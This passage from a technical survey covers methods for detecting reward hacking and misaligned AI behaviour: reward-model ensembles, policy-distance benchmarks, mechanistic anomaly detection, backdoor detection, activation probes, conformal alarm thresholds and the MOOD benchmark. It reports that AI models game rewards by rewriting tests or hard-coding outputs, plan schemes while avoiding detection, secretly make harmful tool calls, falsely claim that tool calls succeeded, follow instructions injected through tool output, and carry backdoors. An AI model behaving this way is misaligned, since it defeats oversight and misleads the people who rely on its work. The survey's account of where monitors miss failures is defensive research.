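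They first used the ensemble for active learning, which means choosing the examples that annotators should label next. For each label, up to a total of 4,096, the method considered 16 pairs and picked the one with the most disagreement, as the pair likely to be most informative. This worked no better than picking pairs at random, although it should have made the models improve faster if disagreement shows what they have yet to learn.

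That failure could have had other causes, such as all pairs being about equally informative. So Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset and used it to generate the labels for new ensembles. Since they knew the oracle's exact preference probabilities, they could measure the error in each prediction without label noise. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. (A value of 1 would mean that ranking predictions by spread also ranked them perfectly by error, and 0 would mean no relationship.) They estimated that spread explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

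Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Earlier work on Atari games and simulated robots used a similar method with networks trained from scratch, and disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks. But Gleave and Irving studied only summarisation, and none of their summaries came from a policy trained against the ensemble.

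### Ensembles during policy training

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, obtained much better results when they used ensembles to train policies. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

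The policy's reward was either the ensemble members' mean score, their lowest score, or the mean with a deduction for disagreement. Under best-of-*n* selection with up to 12,500 answers, all three improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The lowest score and the mean with a deduction showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, those two rewards also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Four or five members were about enough.

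The result most relevant to anomaly detection is that when the policy optimised the mean score, the variance between members almost tripled during training with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. So disagreement rose as the policy moved away from the training data, even though all five members came from the same pretrained model. When the reward included a deduction for disagreement, the variance rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. Low disagreement is then no longer independent evidence that nothing is wrong, because the policy has been trained to keep it low, as with InfoRM's distance penalty.

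Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human preference data. They compared an ensemble of five reward models from separate pretraining runs with an ensemble of five that shared one run. Each ensemble, and a single reward model, chose the best of 64 candidate summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the starting policy's summary 90.0% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with the single model. In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was also least common with separate pretraining.

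However, some reward hacks received high rewards from every ensemble. After training against the ensemble, a policy trained to be helpful wrote roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves fewer chances to be wrong. Policies trained against individual members mostly changed in the same ways, so combining the members didn't help.

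Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. They expect dropout to have the same weakness. The maths example at the start of this section shows how this can happen. All three models give a score of 100 to an answer with 50 steps and 50 checks, so the spread is zero, although no annotator saw an answer like it.

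The Bayesian linear head does a little better here, because its uncertainty grows in proportion to the size of the features. In the example with 101 and 1 on the diagonal, an answer with features (50, 0) has an uncertainty of 5.0, compared with 0.10 for (1, 0). This works only if the backbone produces extreme features for extreme answers.

### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can and cannot detect. Suppose each member's error on an answer is *c* + $v_k$, where *c* is the same for all members and $v_k$ is specific to member *k*. If these parts are independent, then

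$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{K}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(v)$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared error *c* doesn't appear in the formula for disagreement. With five members and Var(*v*) = 1, expected disagreement is 0.8 whether Var(*c*) is 0 or 4, but the variance of the mean's error is 0.2 in one case and 4.2 in the other.

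Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores of several reward models can reveal an error they all share without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. For example, if five models all give an answer 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 5, and the scores are identical in both cases.

Averaging still removes some of the error that members don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how fast the average of an ensemble converges as members are added. How much this helps depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. If *K* members have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

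$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However large *K* gets, this number stays below 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judge models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

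Kohli treated the majority vote of 100 people as the correct answer, and the test was designed to include many items on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings. But the judges were also equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, which has clearer answers. Afrin and Shihab likewise found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

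Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that an answer is familiar or that its score is right. Disagreement is more informative because at least one member must be wrong.

### Whether more diversity helps

One remedy is to make the members less alike. Giving each member a different random sample of the comparisons is easy, but it made no statistically significant improvement in Gleave and Irving's tests. *RewardUQ* instead trains its small heads with a penalty that keeps each head's weights close to their random starting values. The heads therefore keep their initial differences where the comparisons provide little evidence, which is where disagreement is useful.

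Separate pretraining helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, but few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times. They can more easily start from models released by different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula above, five judges from the same family would be equivalent to 1.6 independent judges, and five from different families to 2.1.

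*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an even less consistent benefit. Ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors. Family did matter on one dataset, but the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.4 independent ones there. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

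Mixing model families also failed to stop reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). A policy learned to solve school maths problems, and its reward was the average verdict of four models from different developers, including the policy itself. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy may have raised the average by fooling only some of the evaluators, in which case a detector based on their disagreement might have given a warning.

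Varying the architecture or pretraining of ensemble members doesn't remove errors that come from the preference labels. If annotators preferred padded answers, every member that learns to predict the labels well will overrate padding, and members that predict the labels more accurately will agree about it more closely. Members trained on labels from different groups of annotators might disagree about padding, but only if the groups don't share the bias.

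An ensemble that scores each answer separately also can't detect that a familiar kind of answer has become unusually frequent, however diverse its members are. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, about one in twelve answers in the preference data was a list, so a single list was familiar, even though half of the policy's answers had become lists.

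## Comparing behaviour with a trusted reference

A developer could notice that a policy has started writing half its answers as lists by comparing the whole policy with one that people have already checked.

A policy assigns a probability to each action it might take, and two policies differ to the extent that these probabilities differ. Write *P* for the policy under test, *Q* for the trusted one and *M* for their average. Two standard measures are the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance:

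$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad H^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance are both 0 for identical policies. The first can reach 0.69 (using natural logarithms) and the second can reach 1. If the only two actions are "list" and "not a list", and the trusted policy writes a list 8% of the time while the new one does so 50% of the time, both measures come to 0.12. The KL penalty in ordinary training against a reward model also limits how far the policy moves from a trusted one, which in that case is its own starting point.

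### Polynomaly

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced Polynomaly, the first benchmark for this kind of detection. In one of its simulations, a policy drives some of the cars as traffic from an on-ramp merges onto a highway. The true goal includes short commutes, but the policy is rewarded for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp, so that the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The change happened abruptly at a certain network size, so it was hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller networks.

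In another simulation, the policy tightens or loosens social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, and the reward ignores political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions before any visible signs of infection. Both simulations use hand-written reward formulas, but the policies exploit them in much the same way as policies exploit learned reward models.

For each task, Pan and colleagues chose a small or medium-sized network with an acceptable but not maximal true reward as the trusted policy. One of them then labelled other policies acceptable or problematic by their true reward and dropped the ambiguous ones. The detector has to recover these labels without access to the true reward. It works as follows:

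1. Run the unknown policy in the simulation.
2. At every tenth step in the traffic tasks, or every step in the COVID task, compute both policies' action probabilities in the current situation.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Combine the distances from the whole run into one anomaly score, using either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

The mean and the range can rank policies differently. If a policy matches the trusted one at nine checks and differs by 0.5 at the tenth, the mean is 0.05 and the range is 0.5. If it differs by 0.1 at every check, the mean is 0.1 and the range is 0.

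| Task | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
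| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector had an AUROC below 60% on at least one task. The range did best on COVID, perhaps because the problematic policies differ from the trusted one mainly in the few days when they bring restrictions forward. But a developer who didn't know the answers would have had no obvious reason to choose the range there and the mean at the bottleneck.

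The AUROC figures are also very imprecise. The COVID task has six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which give only 42 pairs to compare. The worst detector ranked 19 of them correctly and the best 37. Two of the traffic tasks have only three acceptable policies each, so moving one of these policies from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by a third.

More policies would make the estimates steadier, but the main difficulty would remain, which is that the distance from the trusted policy doesn't show whether a difference is an improvement or an exploit. The trusted policy isn't the best one available, so a better policy must also behave differently from it. The comparison also uses situations that the unknown policy has reached, and the trusted policy may never have encountered some of them. If it has never encountered a car parked halfway up a ramp, for example,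 its choice there is a poor guide to good driving.

### Benchmarks that break the environment instead

Later benchmarks of anomaly detection in reinforcement learning mostly keep the policy fixed and change its surroundings. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained one policy to land a simulated spacecraft and fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs. They introduced nine faults, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and altered physics, a third of the way through each test run.

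The detector with the best average AUROC, 0.874, predicts the next state from the current state and the policy's action, and flags transitions it predicts badly. Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720 and Mahalanobis distance 0.649. Sensor noise was easy to detect (0.999 for the best detector). The hardest fault changed the physics only when the policy fired the main engine, and no detector exceeded 0.636 on it.

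One detector measures how quickly similar runs drift apart, and its scores naturally rise as a landing proceeds. When Mittag and colleagues compared its scores after each fault with its scores before, its AUROC was 0.901, but because of this rise it also reached 0.812 on runs with no fault. When they instead compared each score with one from a normal run at the same time step, started from the same random seed, the AUROC fell to 0.539.

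Anyone testing a detector on a policy in training could make the same mistake by comparing late answers with early ones. Comparing hacked and normal answers from the same trained policy, as in the InfoRM experiments, avoids this.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Eight of the fifteen detectors flagged normal runs as anomalous when the comparison ignored time. The paper's new detector combines one model that predicts each transition forwards with another that predicts it backwards, and it had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. But a version with only the forward model did about as well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using that one. Much of the detector's accuracy came from averaging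 its scores over 20 steps.

These detectors would probably be of little use against the policy that parks its cars on the ramp. The simulator's physics are unchanged, so each transition is as predictable as before, even though the policy has put the traffic in an unusual state. The follow-up acknowledges this gap and tests a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. Adding the score to the main detector did not clearly help, but the tests covered only faults in the sensors, controls or physics, not in the policy's objective.

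### Christiano's proposal: the normal reason for an output

Comparing actions can't distinguish two policies that produce the same output in different ways. In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking at how the model produces its output instead. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In a trusted set of cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If a thief later replaced it with a fake between two frames of video, the predicted images would look the same, but the diamond's presence would no longer explain them.

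The method would first explain the model's predictions on the trusted set in terms of the model's internal computations. For each new case, it would check how much of the output this explanation accounts for, and flag the case if too much is unexplained. Because this tests whether the model handles an input in the usual way, the method could pass an unusual input and flag an ordinary-looking one.

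ARC states the problem for any function that returns a number, which includes reward models. For a reward model, the task is to tell whether an answer scores well for the same reasons as the trusted answers did. In the earlier mathematics example, this comparison might separate the proof by drawing from the irrelevant code, if the reward model recognises valid reasoning in both drawings and algebra. It wouldn't catch the padded induction proof, because a preference for length is one of the normal reasons for a high score.

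A trusted set may also contain a few unnoticed bad cases. To allow for them, ARC suggests that the developer set a limit ε on the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could explain. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might then be the complete set of good ones, so the detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

Suppose that valid algebra accounts for 90% of the high scores in the trusted set, valid drawings for 9.5% and a rigorous-looking layout for 0.5%, and that ε is 1%. Every set that covers 99% of those scores must include algebra and drawings, but it can leave out layout. The detector therefore flags a new answer that scores well only because of its layout, but not one that scores well because of a valid drawing. If the shares were 99%, 0.6% and 0.4%, algebra alone would cover enough, and the detector would flag valid drawings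 too.

ARC calls false alarms manageable when they come from familiar but rare reasons, and worries more about good solutions that are entirely new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a thief is also a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. After an undisturbed night or a successful defence, both sensors show the diamond in place because it is safe, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could therefore look for a shared cause of the two readings, though ARC has set this idea aside until it has a better account of explanations.

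The proposal mainly lacks a precise definition of an explanation and an efficient way to find one in a large network. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it more likely than not that explaining a network's behaviour is much harder than training the network to produce it.

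### Quirky models and the statistical version

Experiments have so far used a statistical substitute for explaining what the model does on trusted cases. Researchers record the model's internal features on those cases and flag new cases whose features are outliers. They often use the same calculations as for a reward model's features, including the Mahalanobis distance, but apply them to the model that produces the answers.

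To test this, researchers need a model with two known ways of working. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned language models on twelve sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer as well as they could for "Alice". An anomaly detector trained only on Alice's questions detected Bob's with an AUROC of 94%. But EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, later pointed out that a detector could do this perfectly just by detecting the name.

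*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used a harder test, with 16 names to prompt correct answers and 16 to prompt use of the faulty rule. The trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the names for correct answers. The test data came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each kind. This imitates the position of a developer who can check easy answers but must rely on the detector for hard ones. Normal test cases therefore also differ from the trusted data, so a detector that responds to any change will raise false alarms.

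They tested two main kinds of features:

- *Activations* come from various layers of the network.
- *Attribution features* estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if one of its components, an attention head, produced its average output instead. They describe which parts of the network the answer depends on, so they are somewhat closer to Christiano's idea of a reason.

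Johnston and colleagues also distinguished online from offline detectors. An online detector has only the trusted data when it scores a new case, while an offline detector also has all the test cases, without labels. If half of the test cases follow Bob's rule, that half may form a second cluster, and the features will vary unusually widely along the line between the two clusters. The best offline detector finds such directions and combines the distance along the strongest one with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Offline detection is useful when a developer can collect many suspect answers before acting, but not when the first bad answer does serious harm.

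The best offline detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best online detectors reached 0.85 and 0.76. Results varied widely between tasks. The table shows the mean over all detectors and the best result for each task. The best result was picked using the correct labels, so it is better than a developer could expect.

| Task | Mistral 7B, mean | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
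|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |

Anomalies were easy to detect on arithmetic for both models, but Llama's results on the other tasks were mostly near chance. This is partly because Llama never properly learned to behave differently for Bob on three of the five non-arithmetic tasks (science, hemispheres and sentence inference), so there was little to detect. If the 0.79 average includes these tasks, it understates how well the detector works. However, Llama did learn the difference for populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor.

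Another problem with the science questions was that over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had "false", so even the normal test cases were very unlike the trusted data.

The most encouraging result is that the best offline detector still had an AUROC of 0.93 with Mistral on questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer, even though the answers were no different from Alice's. So the features contain information about how the model reached its answer, or at least about which kind of character it was answering for. But a reviewer who checked a flag on one of these questions would find a correct answer.

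Trying more formulas on the same features would probably not help much, because tasks that were easy for one activation-based detector were also easy for the others (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). Attribution features gave a partly independent signal (a correlation of 0.60) and sometimes worked a little where activations failed, but simply combining the two didn't improve the results.

### Whether trusted examples can explain an output

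*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that alters a model's weights instead of comparing activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model and records how well each copy does on the trusted examples and how strongly it still favours the original model's output on the new case. If the same alterations reduce both measurements, the trusted examples and the new case probably depend on the same parts of the network. The less the two measurements vary together, the more anomalous the new case is.

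Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in four altered copies. A new case with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it, so it looks normal. Another with losses of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0, so this trusted example doesn't explain it. The anomaly score usually averages these correlations over the whole trusted set.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, which ARC had also suggested as a test case. In language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 across several kinds of backdoor, including in models deliberately trained to make their activations look normal. In image models, their method averaged 0.93 on a combined measure of detection quality, and the next best method averaged 0.83.

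They explain the success by arguing that a backdoor must avoid interfering with normal behaviour, so it has to rely on weight changes that barely affect normal outputs. Reward hacking probably doesn't work like this. A policy that learns to pad its proofs probably uses the same writing skills as before, and nothing in training requires it to keep the padding separate. Backdoors may therefore be unusually easy to detect.

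### Probes trained on known hacks

A developer who already has examples of reward hacking can train a classifier to recognise it. When the classifier is small and takes a model's internal activations as input, researchers call it a probe. A probe doesn't rely on behaviour being unfamiliar, so it could learn to catch padded proofs even if they are common, as long as somebody has labelled enough of them.

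Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, released 173,561 labelled attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. In some, the model cheated by rewriting the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Their best detector combines probes with simple features of the finished code. Given one cheating and one honest attempt at the same problem, it scored the cheating one higher 99.7% of the time, averaged over problems. This is far more consistent than the results on quirky models, though the two aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ.

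The result depended heavily on which cheating attempts were labelled as bad. When Jiang and colleagues labelled only successful cheating as bad, the detectors still recognised successful cheats. But on problems where the model could edit the tests, their AUROC for attempted cheating, successful or not, was between 0.13 and 0.65. At the low end, the detector usually rated an attempted cheat as less suspicious than honest work. Labelling every attempt as cheating raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 1.00.

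The labels can also come from something other than the behaviour itself. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes linear classifiers that often detect signs of hacking before they appear in the final output. According to Jiang and colleagues, the texts in this work were labelled by whether they came from a model trained to hack or from a control model. A classifier trained on these labels could partly learn to tell the two models apart.

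A probe may not need many examples. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, started from 103 long programming sessions by Qwen3.5-27B, 42 of which ended in a successful hack. They used 24 sessions to find a direction in the model's activations that separates passages about hacking from passages where the model declines to hack. This direction can serve as a monitor, and shifting the activations along it, away from hacking, also reduced reward hacking, including in tasks that didn't involve programming.

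The main weakness of comparing whole policies is that a distance doesn't separate improvements from exploits. Labels can also help with this. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, trained a network to tell a policy's answers after reinforcement learning from those of its starting model. The network's score estimates, up to a constant for each prompt, how much more likely training has made an answer. They split this score into features and used a small set of known hacked answers to find the features unusually active in them. The resulting detector had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 on three kinds of reward hacking, including excessive length and needless refusals, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a threshold on the original reward. Without the hacked examples, the network would show how training had changed the policy, but not which changes were hacks.

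## Setting the alarm threshold, and tests on failures left out of training

A detector gives each answer an anomaly score, and the developer has to decide how high a score must be to trigger an alarm. She usually has plenty of familiar answers but few examples of the failures she is worried about, so she chooses the threshold using familiar answers she has set aside. She runs the detector on them and places the threshold so that a chosen share of their scores exceed it. With 2,000 answers and a target of 1%, the 20 highest scores lie above the threshold.

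These must not be the answers she used to fit the detector. In the earlier example with 128 features, new answers scored much higher than the 500 used for fitting, so a threshold based on those 500 would flag far more than 1% of familiar answers.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses the same idea as a number for each new answer. If the *n* reference answers that she put aside have anomaly scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the new answer scores *s*, then

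$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}$$

where # counts the reference answers that score at least as high as the new one. If there are 999 reference answers and three of them score higher, *p* is (1 + 3)/1000 = 0.004. A developer who wants a false positive rate of at most 1% flags every answer with a *p* of 0.01 or less, so she flags this one.

If the new answer comes from the same source as the reference answers, it is one of 1,000 answers from that source, and its score is equally likely to have any rank. The rule flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is 1%. Ties can only lower this probability, because the formula counts them against flagging. The argument requires the 1,000 answers to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

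The method does not depend on the shape of the score distribution, so it works with any detector. A developer using InfoRM could rank each Mahalanobis distance against those of fresh reference answers instead of assuming that the features are Gaussian.

The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so with fewer than 99 reference answers a 1% alarm can never go off. Small reference sets also make the false positive rate less predictable. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guarantee holds on average over all the reference sets a developer might have drawn, but she has only one. With 999 reference answers and a 1% target, her true false positive rate will typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%. With 99, about one developer in seven would have a rate above 2%. Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid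 for, say, 95% of reference sets.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of alarms for AI agents, calculates the minimum number of reference cases needed for this stronger kind of guarantee. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 independent cases, even if she sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The same formula gives 299 cases for a rate of 1%.

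Thresholds are also hard to set when scores take few distinct values. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each of several thousand emails was phishing, and it gave only 11 different answers. A threshold chosen in the ordinary way for a 1% false positive rate flagged 4.0% of new legitimate emails, probably because many emails shared the score at the cut-off. Conformal p-values reduced this to 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and the false positive rate was 0.1%, far below the target. Averaging three GPT-4o scores per email gave more distinct values and allowed a less strict cut-off, which raised recall to 73.2% with a false positive rate of 0.5%. A judge model that grades answers out of ten would have the same problem.

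### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers false alarms on familiar answers but not recall. A detector that ignored its input and returned a random number would satisfy the guarantee but catch only 1% of bad answers.

A high AUROC doesn't ensure good recall at a strict threshold either. One of Gao's monitors read an agent's internal activations to predict whether it would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. The agent made up to ten attempts at each task, and Gao set the threshold so that false alarms would affect at most 5% of tasks. At that threshold the monitor flagged none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the instructions.

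False alarms accumulate when a detector checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, ten checks on a harmless task will raise at least one alarm about 40% of the time. A developer whose detector examines every step of a long task should therefore compute one score per task, such as the highest step score, and set the threshold on that.

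The false alarm guarantee also fails when normal cases no longer resemble the reference set. Bista and colleagues calibrated a detector on legitimate emails from one collection, and at a 1% target it flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another. Gao's thresholds for a 10% rate produced false alarms on 18.7% to 20% of test cases. The increase was much larger in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), which tested detectors on agents that used tools absent from the training data. One simple detector's false positive rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the domain, to 50–72%.

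### How MOOD keeps failures unfamiliar

Measuring recall on unfamiliar failures requires failures that the detector was not trained on. These are hard to find because developers train safety classifiers on vast collections of known failures, and they will probably train the next version on any new failure a researcher finds. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the training data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), supplies a training set that leaves out several known kinds of failure, and researchers may build a monitor only from this set and a pretrained language model.

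The training set combines 533,620 general examples of following instructions with 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts for the labelled conversations come from Anthropic's published comparison data. One language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each response was. The seven kinds of failure held out for testing are:

- *Jailbreaks*, where a disguised or manipulative prompt gets the assistant to answer a harmful request.
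- *Missing tools*, where the assistant claims that a failed function call succeeded, or pretends to have a function that doesn't exist.
- *Hidden tool use*, where the assistant secretly makes a harmful function call, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger.
- *Insecure code*, where the assistant writes code with security holes.
- *Scheming*, where the assistant's reasoning reveals a malicious plan and an intention to avoid detection.
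- *Extreme sycophancy*, where the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- *Controlling*, where the assistant nudges the user towards self-destructive behaviour.

The prompts for scheming, sycophancy and controlling resemble those in the training set, so only the responses are unusual. For the other four failures, the prompts are unusual too.

Pretraining data will have included descriptions of most of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a classifier learns from later training which behaviour counts as unsafe. They also had a language model search samples of the training data for each failure's defining property. It flagged 0.3% to 2.9% of the labelled conversations for six of the failures and 7.8% for controlling, and they attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. But the classifier also caught controlling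 more often than any other failure, so some of that success may come from similar training examples.

### Perplexity and the combined score

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned language models as safety classifiers and combined them with a Mahalanobis detector, a perplexity detector, or both. The Mahalanobis detector used the classifier's features at the last token of the conversation, with safe training conversations as the reference set.

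Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each next token a probability. For a text of *T* tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if each had a probability of 1/50, it would be 50. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a second language model to predict the safe training conversations, so a high perplexity suggests that a new conversation is unlike those conversations.

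Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) reports that adding meaningless repetitions to sentences lowered their perplexity. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), which used a more recent model, a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence with an unusual use of the word "carrot" had the highest. A check that flags only high perplexity would therefore miss repetitive text. This is a serious problem for reward models, since severe repetition was one of the hacks that GPT-4 looked for in the InfoRM experiments. A developer could also flag unusually low perplexity, much like the typicality test for images described earlier.

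Feng and colleagues add the scores together:

$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{classifier}} + \lambda \, S_{\text{detector}}$$

The weight λ compensates for the different scales of the two scores. Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while the classifier's outputs were much smaller. Suppose λ is 0.05 and the classifier gives two conversations the same reassuring score of −3, but their distances are 60 and 100. Their combined scores are 0 and 2, so a threshold of 1.5 flags only the second.

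Feng and colleagues raised λ, which sets the detector's influence, as far as they could without reducing the classifier's recall on *familiar* unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. They did not choose λ to catch the most held-out failures, because that would have defeated the purpose of holding them out. To use both detectors, they first normalised the two anomaly scores and averaged them.

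### Recall on the held-out failures

The table shows recall with Gemma 2 9B as the base model. Each threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Classifier alone | Ensemble of five classifiers | Classifier + perplexity | Classifier + Mahalanobis | Classifier + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
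| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
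| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

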